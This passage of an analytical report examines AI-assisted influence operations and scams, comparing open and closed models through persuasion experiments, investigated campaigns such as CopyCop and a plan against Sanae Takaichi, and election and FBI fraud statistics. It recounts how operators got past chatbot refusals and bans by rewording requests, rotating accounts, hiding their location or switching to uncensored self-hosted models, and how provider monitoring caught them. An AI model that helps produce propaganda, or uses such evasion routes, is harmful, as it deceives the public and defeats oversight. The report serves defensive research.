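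### How long the effects last

The persuasive effect of a chatbot conversation fades, but part of it can last at least a month. In the 2025 conversation study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Chen, Kalla and colleagues found in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) that 57% of the effect of a conversation about immigration remained after five weeks.

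In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to detect. The models' lead over people had therefore shrunk from more than five points to 1.5. After that long, a closed model's lead of one or two points over an open one would be hard to detect.

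A small lasting effect could still matter if an election were close or if people had such conversations repeatedly. None of these follow-ups tested repeated exposure, and they measured opinions on policy rather than belief in an invented story. Memory of an invented story might fade faster than a change in opinion, or it might remain as a vague suspicion after people forget the details.

### From a survey to life online

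Participants in these experiments had agreed to take part, usually for pay, and in most cases the researchers showed them the material directly. Chen and colleagues use an old distinction in political science that divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Surveys measure acceptance, since participants receive the message as part of the study. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, with 10,417 participants, conversations with Claude changed opinions about as much as videos did, including real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. The estimates Hedrih reported for the cost of persuading a voter come from this work and include the cost of reaching people.

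Even a large effect on readers can change very few minds if few people read the content. Suppose a fake local newspaper puts a headline in front of 1,000 people and 20 of them read the article. If it works as well as GPT-3's propaganda did, about four more people will agree with its claim immediately afterwards. If the effect fades as it did after conversations with GPT-4o, one or two of them will still agree a month later. A writer as good as the original propagandists would add less than one person to the initial four, while doubling the number of readers would add another four. The 2% readership is invented, but the comparison holds at any low figure and is consistent with the argument of *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*.

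People also choose what to read. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will continue to see little political news, however much of it AI produces, and that lasting changes in mass opinion will remain difficult to achieve. The paper also predicts that AI will matter more by helping groups with few resources produce material they could not before. A cheap open model might make a difference to these groups, although they are also the least able to pay for an audience.

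Distrust offers some protection, but it seems to come from experience rather than labels. Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot was just as persuasive when it identified itself as AI as when it claimed to be human. In the quiz experiments, people became warier once they had seen through a deception. After participants had stayed highly confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, the rate at which they followed Claude's advice fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. The drop for DeepSeek was similar. A fake account that argues with the same people every week could lose their trust in this way, but a website with a constant stream of new visitors doesn't face that risk.

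Corrective messages can also undo the damage. After Costello and colleagues told participants that the chatbot had misled them and had it rebut its own false claims, belief in the conspiracy theory fell below its starting level. Few readers outside a laboratory get such a prompt and personal correction, so this reversal does not show what usually happens. Participants were also much less willing to spread the theory than to believe it. Three of the four newer models produced no significant increase in the share who would post in its favour, and GPT-5.2 produced a large decrease.

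Conversation may persuade people more than a post does because it holds their attention better. Participants in a 2025 study could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, but they stayed for seven on average. Talking with GPT-4o shifted their views 41% more than reading a 200-word message by the same model, and the difference was 52% for GPT-4.5. However, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

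In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) had 22 people exchange messages for a week with a human operator and an AI agent, both of whom they believed to be human. Participants trusted the AI agent more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human. With so few participants, the difference amounts to only a handful of people. But a romance scammer needs only a handful of victims, because each may lose a lot of money. Losses that large also take this kind of scam out of the low-severity class. Three commercial safety filters detected none of the scam conversations tested in the study, since friendly messages look harmless one at a time. Screening of that kind would therefore give a closed service little advantage over an open model.

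A political operator has a harder task, because thousands of strangers must each be willing to talk to the operator's chatbot. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, but on services that a few companies control. Those companies already have the audience that an operator with a downloaded model would have to find or buy, and they can decide which positions their models will argue for.

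## Investigated campaigns and the models behind them

Experiments can't show which models real operators choose or how they find an audience, so the best evidence comes from campaigns that AI companies, security firms and academics have exposed. A Russian network known as CopyCop, or Storm-1516, is the most useful case because it used a closed model first and open ones later.

### CopyCop with a closed model

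CopyCop publishes pro-Russian and anti-Ukrainian stories on websites that pass for local newspapers. According to *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), a report by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, John Mark Dougan very likely runs the sites. Dougan, an American living in Moscow, has support from a Moscow centre for "geopolitical expertise" and from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

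One of the network's early sites, DCWeekly, posed as a Washington news outlet. In 2023 it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite other outlets' articles with a political slant. In *Generative propaganda* (PNAS Nexus, 2025), Morgan Wack and colleagues compared the site's articles from before and after the change. The site published more articles on a wider range of subjects after it adopted the model. In a survey experiment, the later articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

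The number of items rose while the effect on each reader held steady, much as the cost models and the experiments with GPT-3 would predict. However, the study follows a single site, which may have gained money or staff at the same time as the new tool. The case does show that a closed model was not a major obstacle to this kind of work.

### CopyCop with open models

In the first months of 2025, up to September, the network set up about 300 websites, 94 of them aimed at Germany and at least 141 posing as French news outlets. It had also started publishing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. Recorded Future concluded that the operators were now very likely running uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 on their own servers.

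Several pieces of evidence support this. At a meeting in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan mentioned an uncensored Llama model and said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to train Western models on. A web address linked to him showed the login page of a program for chatting with self-hosted models. In a French television interview, his screen showed a script that called Ollama, software for running models locally. The Washington Post and the US Treasury had already reported that the GRU paid for his AI servers.

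There is good evidence that CopyCop hosts its own models, but identifying the particular versions is an educated guess. An article on one fake American site included a stray line of model output giving its knowledge cut-off as January 2023. Recorded Future looked for uncensored models with a similar cut-off and settled on the two most popular, each with eight billion parameters. A model's stated cut-off date is often wrong, and the company calls the underlying model Llama 3 in some parts of its report and Llama 3.1 in another.

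Dougan's comments in Moscow suggest that the network switched because he disliked what Western models wrote. He complained that they were biased and that there were "no very good models for AI to amplify Russian news." Recorded Future does not report that a ban drove him away, so the case doesn't show that monitoring made the closed model too expensive, which is the condition for switching in Musser's cost model. Because the GRU was paying for the servers, cost may have had little influence on the decision.

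The open models also caused problems for the operators. One story about a supposed Russian attack plan ended with a note that "this rewrite aims to provide a clear and concise summary". Other pages suggest that the operators struggled to get output in JSON, a structured format that software can use to post articles automatically. Recorded Future judges that the uncensored models probably hampered the network, because removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions.

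This handicap is probably small. Operators are partly to blame for publishing text without reading it, as they were with the ChatGPT refusals that appeared on Twitter. A simple search for phrases such as "knowledge cutoff" would catch many of the mistakes. The suspected models also date from 2024, and a newer model of the same size should handle the formatting better.

The mistakes also did not affect the most important part of the operation, its original material. Most of what CopyCop's websites publish is rewritten news, which makes them look like working newspapers. The operators add a few invented "investigations", deepfakes and interviews with fake whistleblowers, which the Moscow centre and Dougan probably prepare. Only six of 35 sites aimed at Americans had carried such material or been mentioned on social media; the other 29 were just republishing rewritten news.

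Pro-Russian influencers then spread the invented stories. Recorded Future says the stories regularly draw many reactions from real users, and rates them on the Breakout Scale, a six-point scale from the Brookings Institution that many investigators use. Category One means the material stayed in one community on one platform, Category Three that it reached several communities on several platforms, and Category Four that mainstream media picked it up. CopyCop's stories routinely reach Category Three or Four and have occasionally reached Five.

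A small open model was therefore good enough to produce CopyCop's background text. Nobody has measured how much that text helps. If readers seldom look at a site's other pages, the network could do almost as well without AI text. Dougan has described another purpose, filling the web with pro-Russian articles for chatbots to absorb or retrieve. Publishing many articles could serve that purpose even if no person reads them, though Recorded Future does not measure the effect.

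### A similar network that used Claude

Anthropic's *Countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network that resembles CopyCop but used a closed model. Anthropic traced it to LKM Company, a French advertising agency that apparently changed political sides to suit its customers. The agency used Claude to write original articles and to rewrite real ones with opposite political slants for different audiences. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites. Around 70 matching X accounts and more than 250 fake commenters promoted the articles.

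Claude seems to have handled the production work well. Every request specified JSON, an exact length and three or four links to other pages on the site, and the agency could publish the results automatically. But most of the articles got little visible response. Anthropic put the network in Category Two, and there was no sign that it had spread beyond its own sites and accounts.

The network with the better model thus had the smaller audience. The comparison is rough, because the French network was months old and Anthropic interrupted it early, whereas CopyCop had been building its connections for years. But it fits the view that CopyCop reaches people mainly through its influencers, whom the French agency lacked and could not get from a language model.

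### A refused plan that went ahead

The clearest example of a refusal failing to stop a campaign involves a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement, described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026). In mid-October 2025, the user asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister soon afterwards. The plan had six parts, including negative comments, complaints to politicians from fake foreign residents, accusations of far-right sympathies and anger over American tariffs.

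ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. Five of the six parts remained. The progress report named a hashtag, which OpenAI's investigators found on X, the blogging service Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese art-sharing site. Many of the accounts that used it were created in late October.

The campaign reached almost nobody. None of its YouTube videos had more than four views when OpenAI checked, and its most popular picture on Pixiv had 108. The user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. Those removals probably hindered the campaign more than ChatGPT's refusal did.

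It is not known whether the operators took their request to an open model. The user's reports describe extensive use of locally run models for translation, monitoring, profiling and writing. According to one report, teams in the user's province had tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, both Chinese open models, and YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this, and nothing links any of these models to the Takaichi plan.

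People could have finished the plan themselves, since the user had already written most of it and another report claimed that 300 people in the province worked on influence operations. An account on Pixiv labelled four of its five anti-Takaichi cartoons as AI-generated. They don't appear to come from OpenAI's models, but the tool that made them could have been open or closed. The case is good evidence that refusing one user does not stop a well-staffed organisation, but weak evidence that open models made the refusal ineffective, since the campaign might have gone ahead without them.

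The same user's reports also describe activity that is not low-severity, including forged American court documents, a faked obituary for a living dissident, and officers who posed as US immigration officials to intimidate a critic. A dissident who gives up public life after months of this has suffered serious harm, even if few people saw each message.

### Rewording, new accounts and several models at once

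After a refusal, operators have easier options than moving to an open model, such as asking again in milder terms. A Turkish technology company used Claude to build a system for manipulating Malaysian politics, with about a thousand fake accounts. When Claude objected to material it identified as political defamation, the user negotiated cleaner wording and continued. In another of Anthropic's cases, Claude refused a Russian operator's request to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants. Being named might have led security forces to act against them. The operator attributed the story to anonymous sources instead, so the refusal may have protected someone even though the propaganda continued.

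Someone misusing a model can also open more accounts. One person in rural Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 1,500 false headlines and 300 invented stories supporting the Awami League, which lost power in 2024. The operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Losing any one account cannot have been much of a setback for someone who could get 29.

Some operators use several services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that this was becoming more common, and described a Russian operation that returned after an earlier disruption and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. After OpenAI passed on a tip about repeat offenders on its service, Anthropic found a political marketer in Kenya who requested tweets from Claude in batches of 50. Operators can therefore substitute one closed model for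 another, and a study that looked only for moves from closed to open models would miss much of the switching.

### Operators who stayed with closed models

Companies that own closed models keep catching campaign operators, including some who could surely run a model of their own. If monitoring easily drove operators to open models, there should be few left for these companies to catch.

Rybar is a network of Russian propaganda channels whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. People linked to it used ChatGPT to translate material and write batches of comments, which were then posted by accounts with no declared connection to Rybar. One of them also asked ChatGPT to edit proposals for interfering in African politics, the most ambitious of which would cost up to $600,000 a year. Anyone with that budget could afford a processor to run an open model. OpenAI put the operation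 at the top of Category Three because its posts spread widely on social media, although no mainstream outlet picked them up and OpenAI found no sign that the African projects had gone ahead.

A fraud operation in Cambodia used ChatGPT and an automated chatbot built on OpenAI's models to run a fake dating agency for Indonesian men. It bought social media advertisements aimed at people interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The chatbot posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men to Telegram, where staff used ChatGPT to keep up the romance and then pressed them to pay for a series of "tasks". OpenAI thinks the scheme probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. The scammers' own messages suggest an income of thousands of dollars a day, which OpenAI could not verify. In one letter, the scammers demanded 20.5 million rupiah, about $1,200 (OpenAI's report gives $12,000, apparently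 by mistake). Although the individual messages were routine, the scheme was not a low-severity deception for its victims.

Two groups of Chinese accounts did much worse. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) says that one group wrote comments blaming data centres for Americans' electricity bills, while the other criticised US tariffs and technology policy. Both stayed in Category One, and most of the posts drew little or no response.

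These operators had free access to capable Chinese open models. OpenAI blocks users in China, so they disguised their location to use ChatGPT. OpenAI says it cannot tell why they chose an American model. They may have wanted better English or ready-made images, or they may just have liked the product and not expected anyone to notice. Whatever the reason, the risk of a ban did not deter them. Musser's suggestion that convenience can matter more than cost fits this case better than the cost condition does.

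In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) exposed a fake think tank, the International Burke Institute, which published an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. ChatGPT wrote social media posts to promote it. Most of the research on the institute's website was stolen. Of the 36 articles OpenAI checked, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, sometimes under the wrong author's name. Copying costs even less than running an open model, and the copied work contains real expertise. The institute's own accounts had few followers, though related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 each. OpenAI placed the campaign at the low end of Category Three.

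OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes the most successful closed-model campaigns. A Russian group ran another think tank, the Social Research Center, in Latin America under a fictitious director, Mia Clark. It hired local researchers, who wrote most of its reports and apparently did not know whom they were working for. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the group used ChatGPT for fake leaked documents and the scripts of fake recordings.

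One fake recording, which appeared during protests in Bolivia in May, featured a supposed employee of the state water company saying that the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government denied this. In Ecuador, fact-checkers responded to a false video about the recruitment of citizens to fight for Ukraine. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that OpenAI rated the campaign Category Five.

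An Iranian operation in the same report invented seven journalists and offered their work to editors. It got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had almost two million Facebook followers, but the articles often drew few comments or shares. OpenAI rated the operation Category Four.

The table sets these cases side by side. A category number refers to the Breakout Scale.

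| Campaign | Operator | Model | What AI did | How it came to light | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCWeekly, 2023 | CopyCop | Closed (OpenAI) | Rewrote news articles | Outside researchers studied the site | More articles on more subjects |
| CopyCop sites, 2025 | Russian network with reported GRU funding | Open (uncensored Llama 3) | Wrote background articles | Leftover text, linked servers, Dougan's own remarks | Usually 3 or 4, occasionally 5 |
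| 70 fake news sites | French advertising agency | Closed (Claude) | Wrote and rewrote articles | Anthropic's investigation | 2 |
| Takaichi campaign | User linked to Chinese law enforcement | ChatGPT refused to plan it; other tools unknown | Edited a progress report | The user's requests to ChatGPT | At most 4 views per video and 108 per picture |
| Rybar-linked posts | Russian propaganda network | Closed (OpenAI) | Translated and wrote posts | OpenAI's investigation | Top of 3 |
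| Fake dating agency | Scammers in Cambodia | Closed (OpenAI) | Wrote advertisements and conversations | OpenAI's investigation | Probably hundreds of victims a month |
| Data centre and tariff posts | Two China-linked groups | Closed (OpenAI) | Wrote comments and drew cartoons | OpenAI's investigation | 1 |
| Burke Institute | Operators in Russia | Closed (OpenAI) | Wrote promotional posts | OpenAI's investigation | Low end of 3 |
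| Social Research Center | Russian group | Closed (OpenAI) and other tools | Wrote reports, fake documents and scripts | OpenAI's investigation | 5 |
| Invented journalists | Operators in Iran | Closed (OpenAI) | Improved articles and pitches to editors | OpenAI's investigation | 4 |

### Why the table says little about how common open models are

Closed models far outnumber open ones in the table, mostly because their misuse is easier to detect. OpenAI and Anthropic can search their own users' records, but nobody has such records for people who run a model on their own machines. Investigators learned about CopyCop's models because Dougan talked about them and the articles contained mistakes. They learned about the Chinese teams' local models only because one member described them to ChatGPT.

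Suppose 100 influence operations use closed models and another 100 use open ones. If AI companies detect 30 of the first group, and outside investigators identify the model in five of the second, the published record will contain six closed-model operations for every open one, even though the two groups are the same size. The real detection rates are unknown, so researchers can't correct the record for this distortion.

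The bias also skews the sample toward careless operators. A discreet team that runs a recent open model and proofreads its articles would leave little evidence. Even if investigators found its websites, they might not be able to tell which model it used, or whether it used one at all. CopyCop may therefore be a poor guide to how much trouble open models cause their users, because it was discovered through that trouble.

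Each company also sees only part of an operation that uses several services. Anthropic linked its case in the Central African Republic to Politology, an organisation that grew out of the Wagner mercenary group's influence work. OpenAI found signs of a connection between Politology and the Social Research Center in Latin America. If both are right, one organisation was using two closed services on two continents, and neither company could have discovered this from its own records alone.

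Estimates of reach are biased in both directions. An AI company may catch a campaign while its operators are still building it, which lowers the average reach of the cases it reports. Anthropic says it stopped several of the nine operations it reported before they could find an audience. Outside investigators tend to notice a campaign after it has spread, so their cases will look more successful. This is another reason to be cautious about CopyCop's higher ratings.

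The companies have commercial interests too. OpenAI and Anthropic sell closed models, and their reports advertise the value of supervision. OpenAI's June report concerned criticism of data centres and false claims about OpenAI itself. Recorded Future sells intelligence about networks like CopyCop. These interests don't make the findings false, and outsiders have confirmed some of them. The false think tank listed at least three current or former Council on Foreign Relations experts. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, published by the Council, reports that none had heard of it. But the companies choose which cases to publish, and outsiders can't inspect the ones they leave out.

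### Accounts and advertising mattered more than the text

Despite these biases, the cases give some idea of what determines reach, because some allow comparisons within a single operation. The best comparison comes from Rybar, where a user asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in one request and OpenAI found six of them under different accounts on X. The most popular tweet had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

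Since the same model wrote all the tweets at the same time, neither the quality of the model nor the use of AI can explain the gap. The number of followers explains much of it but not all, because the larger account had about 725 times as many followers but its tweet got more than 2,600 times as many views. X's recommendation system may have favoured the larger account, or that account's tweet may have been better. One batch of six tweets is also a very small sample.

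Other cases suggest the same. The Cambodian scammers reached their audience through paid advertising. Anthropic found that the operations with the widest genuine reach worked through state media, including a radio station in the Central African Republic that broadcast the operators' material every day. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI's investigators found that placing false stories in established outlets seemed to reach more people than running fake social media accounts. Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helped operators write and translate more but did not solve their main problem, distribution.

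The invented Iranian journalists are the strongest counterexample. An editor who reads a submission before accepting it cares about the writing, and ChatGPT improved both the articles and the pitches, so better text may have won the operation access to an audience. OpenAI's February report describes a similar Russian operation, which placed articles in African news outlets under the name of a Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles under that name but no credible evidence that he existed. The Facebook pages associated with him did poorly, and the largest had about 3,000 followers.

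Fluent prose can help an article get distributed when it must get past an editor, though for a post from a fake account, the account's following matters far more than the prose. An open model could probably write fluently enough for this too, since the articles were of ordinary length and the operators could revise them, but nobody has tested this directly.

The Breakout Scale also exaggerates the success of planted articles. The invented journalists received a Four because news outlets carried their work, although it often drew little reaction. Rybar received a Three even though a single tweet had more than 150,000 views. The scale measures how far a story has travelled from its starting point, not how many people read or believed it. A government denial, which helped justify the Five for the Latin American campaign, shows that officials noticed a false story but not how many citizens believed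 it, and the denial may itself have exposed new people to the story.

### What monitoring revealed

Closed models did not prevent the campaigns in the table, but the models' owners learned a great deal from watching those campaigns. Much of the information came from routine office work. The Chinese user asked for help with progress reports that described more than 100 tactics, work on over 200 Western platforms and the results of 50,000 posts. Fewer than 150 of those posts had received more than 300 shares or comments, a success rate below 0.3%. An outside researcher could hardly have obtained these figures from the posts alone.

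NPR reports that the Russian group in Latin America mostly used ChatGPT to write to its superiors. Its requests covered wages, hiring and firing, which led OpenAI to conclude that the Russians controlled the Social Research Center rather than just worked for it. In the Burke Institute case, ChatGPT wrote only a few promotional posts, but investigators followed them to a website full of stolen research that no AI model had produced.

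Some of this knowledge helped other defenders. AI companies share account names and web addresses with platforms, which can then remove accounts they might not have recognised. OpenAI, in turn, began investigating the Godsin articles after a lead from Meta, and Anthropic found the Central African operation through a tip from investigators who track Wagner. People with no access to any model's records therefore deserve much of the credit. In the extreme case, CopyCop, outsiders mapped the sites through shared servers and batches of registered web addresses without any help from an AI company.

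The internal reports may be inaccurate because operators had reasons to exaggerate to their managers, just as scammers may inflate their earnings. OpenAI checked the Chinese user's claims against public posts and found the hashtag, the fake obituary and accounts that impersonated dissidents. It could not check the claims about local models or offline activity. Internal reports are therefore more reliable about methods than about results, unless someone can confirm the results independently.

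Monitoring was also slow in some cases. The invented Iranian journalists had been publishing for about 15 months when OpenAI exposed them, although it isn't clear how long they had been using ChatGPT. A company can learn about an operation while the operator is using its service, but after a ban it can't see what the operator does next. Anthropic says that even without a ban, it can't see what happens after a campaign goes live and depends on others for that information.

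Refusing a harmful request need not have the same drawback. The Chinese user came back to ChatGPT after it refused to help with the Takaichi plan, and OpenAI learned from the later request that the campaign had gone ahead. A closed model can therefore refuse to help with propaganda and still provide evidence about the people behind it, as long as they keep using it for their paperwork. Every published case gives them a reason to stop doing so. A small open model can easily edit a staff report, so an operator could move that work to a private machine with very little loss, and investigators would then lose some of their best evidence.

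## Measurements of spread and total harm

Investigated campaigns are a small and skewed sample, so researchers can't use them to estimate how much AI-made deception people encounter or how much total harm it does. They have to start from a known total, such as all the fraud people reported in a year, and work out how much of it involved AI. Several such counts now exist, some from elections held in 2026. AI's share is usually small in the counts that give one. Hardly any of the counts distinguish open from closed models.

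### Elections in 2024 and 2026

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan tested many commentators' expectation that AI-made lies would flood the 2024 elections. They examined all 78 uses of AI that WIRED had recorded in that year's elections worldwide, and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. In many of these, candidates used AI to improve their own campaign material, for instance by translating a speech. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated that making something similar without AI, such as by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

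That is cheap for one striking video but would be expensive for each of ten thousand articles, so the cost test is of little use for assessing text in bulk. The database also includes only cases that journalists noticed. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that it may have many gaps, and cite a German Marshall Fund list that has 133 entries and covers a somewhat longer period.

People make "cheap fakes" without AI, using actors, ordinary editing or footage from another event. Among the falsehoods about the US election that the News Literacy Project documented, cheap fakes were seven times as common as AI-generated content. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to one. The security expert Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI had not driven two of the biggest false stories of the US campaign, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief.

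AI tools have improved much since then, and campaigns now spend substantial sums on advertisements that use them. *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) identified 164 American political advertisements that used AI by early September 2026, up from 33 in May, and 69% of the 164 carried no disclaimer. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), published after the November election, reported that spending on such advertisements was more than 3,000 times its 2024 level. This implies a 2024 total of only about $60,000, so part of the increase may come from more thorough counting.

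Spending on campaign advertising had passed $7 billion by October 29, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so the $187 million is less than 3% of the total. The true share is higher, because viewers often can't tell that an advertisement used AI. But the count includes any advertisement with AI visuals, and many of these may have deceived nobody.

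The headline of Javaid (2026) is *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. About 90% of the AI advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups, and Republicans had a bad election. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the most deepfaked candidates in the country, won the Senate race in Texas. His win rules out a decisive effect in Texas but not a smaller one, because nobody knows how many votes he would have won without the deepfakes.

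Fact-checkers' counts for 2026 are less informative about AI. By October 26, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, had found 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the midterms on 12 platforms. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) notes that NewsGuard did not describe all the claims as AI-generated. In Spain, which voted on November 29, a quarter of the falsehoods that a fact-checking alliance debunked were unfounded claims of electoral fraud. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) also mentions AI-generated videos of candidates but does not give their share. One in five of nearly 1,200 election-related TikTok videos alleged fraud, and anyone with a phone can make such a video without AI.

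A few individual fact-checks do identify AI. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) describes four fabrications that the fact-checking site Lead Stories debunked just before the midterms. Two were fake television news clips with AI-generated voices, including one in which a politician supposedly threatened to cut his staff in half with an axe. The other two circulated as well but didn't need AI: a fake post attributed to President Trump and a story about destroyed ballots from a Facebook page labelled "comedian".

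### Thousands of sites, unknown numbers of readers

The best count of fake news sites also comes from NewsGuard. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, reports that NewsGuard had identified 3,006 "AI content farms" by March 17, 2026. These sites publish large amounts of AI-written and often inaccurate news, and many exist to earn advertising revenue rather than to spread propaganda.

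The Decoder reports that the number of sites had doubled in a year and was growing by 300 to 500 a month. Doubling to about 3,000 in a year means adding only about 125 sites a month on average, so either growth had accelerated sharply or NewsGuard had become better at finding sites. The second explanation is at least partly right, because NewsGuard had just begun using automated detection from Pangram Labs.

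Neither figure measures how many people read the sites. If each had 100 real readers a day, all 3,006 would have about 300,000, fewer than one large newspaper's website. The total could be many times higher if a few sites ranked high in search results. A site whose visitors are mostly bots can also cost its advertisers money without misleading anyone.

### Fraud losses

Fraud statistics come closer to measuring harm, because victims report what they lost. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted complaints involving AI separately for the first time in its 2025 figures. The table uses totals from PPC Land and iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

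| FBI figures for 2025 | Involving AI | All | AI share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Complaints | 22,364 | 1,008,597 | 2.2% |
| Reported losses | $893 million | $20.877 billion | 4.3% |
| Losses to investment scams | $632 million | $8.6 billion | 7.3% |

The FBI thinks the AI figures may be too low, and SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". Someone who loses money to a fluent email cannot know whether a model wrote it. The figures may also include some losses where scammers didn't use AI, since any complaint that refers to AI counts. A victim could blame AI wrongly or have bought shares in a fictitious AI company. Even a correct count would not show how much of the money scammers would have stolen without AI.

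The average loss in complaints involving AI was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints, and investment scams accounted for 71% of the AI-related losses. So most of the measured harm falls outside the low-severity class. The patio-furniture scam that Squire simulated belongs under non-payment and non-delivery, a category in which IC3 recorded losses of $503 million, or 2.4% of the total, whether or not AI was involved. The true figure must be higher, since few people report a $35 loss to the FBI. Cheap automated conversation would multiply these small, unreported losses.

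### The case that demand limits misinformation

Cheaper production did not lead to a visible surge in political deception. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier offered an explanation in 2023, before most of this evidence existed. They addressed fears that generative AI would make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and more personalized.

On quantity, they argued that the internet already held far more misinformation than anyone consumed. Most people see little of it, and a small minority who distrust institutions or feel strongly about politics see most of it. These people already have plenty, so additional articles mainly compete with existing ones. On quality, they pointed out that propagandists could already make convincing fakes but usually made crude ones, which worked well enough on people inclined to believe them. A personalised message still has to reach its target,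 and the evidence that personalisation makes it more persuasive was thin. Later experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues support them on that point.

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* restates the case and concludes that people have overestimated AI's influence on election results. Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar argument about demand. They add that the argument may apply best to polarised countries with close races, where well-funded parties already give voters all the partisan material they want. New material might make more difference in a place with few news outlets, or in a language that propagandists used to neglect.

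*Generative Propaganda* (2025), a separate work from Wack's study of CopyCop with the same title, disputes part of this explanation. It finds that influencers and political consultants often use AI openly, or to promote their own side, because deceiving people carries legal and reputational risks. It also treats social context, rather than cost or quality, as a main limit on whether content resonates and spreads. If that is right, a free model gives a propagandist little advantage, because it can't fit a message to an audience's concerns unless the operator understands them.

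The demand argument is much less convincing for fraud. A partisan may want to read that the other side's candidate is corrupt, but a fraud victim doesn't want to pay a fake delivery fee. Fraudsters exploit demand for something real, such as cheap furniture or a good investment, and can find another victim with each additional conversation. Kapoor and Narayanan set scams aside for related reasons, noting that more sophisticated videos could make scams more convincing.

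### Swarms that distribute their own content

The strongest reply to the demand argument is that AI may soon do more than write. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a policy article by 22 researchers in *Science*, describes groups of AI agents that each control a lasting online persona. The agents coordinate, join existing communities and adapt to how people there behave. An operator would no longer need to attract readers to a website, because the personas would already be in the conversations those readers follow.

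The Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* identifies the main danger as "synthetic consensus". People reasonably treat agreement among many independent strangers as evidence of what is true or normal. If one operator controls the strangers, their agreement is no stronger evidence than a single opinion, but it still looks independent. This could influence people who never seek out misinformation, so it challenges Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument more seriously than a larger supply of articles does.

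In Musser's cost model, a post from an unmonitored closed model costs $1.09 when distribution costs $1 a post. If agents automated distribution and cut its cost to ten cents, each post would cost 19 cents, and the same budget would buy more than five times as many. Even then, monitoring could add only 3.5% to the campaign's cost before the operator switched to an open model.

However, that calculation assumes that an operator could keep using a closed service. Thousands of personas posting around the clock would leave a far more conspicuous pattern in the provider's records than a few hundred requests to rewrite articles. Private use of an open model may therefore help a swarm more than any other low-severity deception.

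The *Science* article, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, is an argument about what such systems could do, and it doesn't measure any swarm that changed opinion. The nearest real cases, the French agency's fake commenters and the accounts in the Takaichi campaign, are discouraging for operators. More patient and better disguised personas might survive longer, but they would also be harder to count, so the lack of known successes is only moderate evidence that there are none. The article proposes defences including continuous detection and better ways to establish where content comes from. Most of these would work the same way whether the agents ran on open or closed models.

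### Falsehoods in ordinary chatbot answers

The demand argument also assumes that people who want true information can find it, but on some subjects nobody has published any. Researchers call these gaps data voids. A chatbot that searches the web about one of these subjects may find only the propagandist's version and pass it on to a user who asked in good faith.

The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. The researchers wrote questions about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote but mainstream outlets hardly cover. They analysed 128 answers about contested or false claims from each model.

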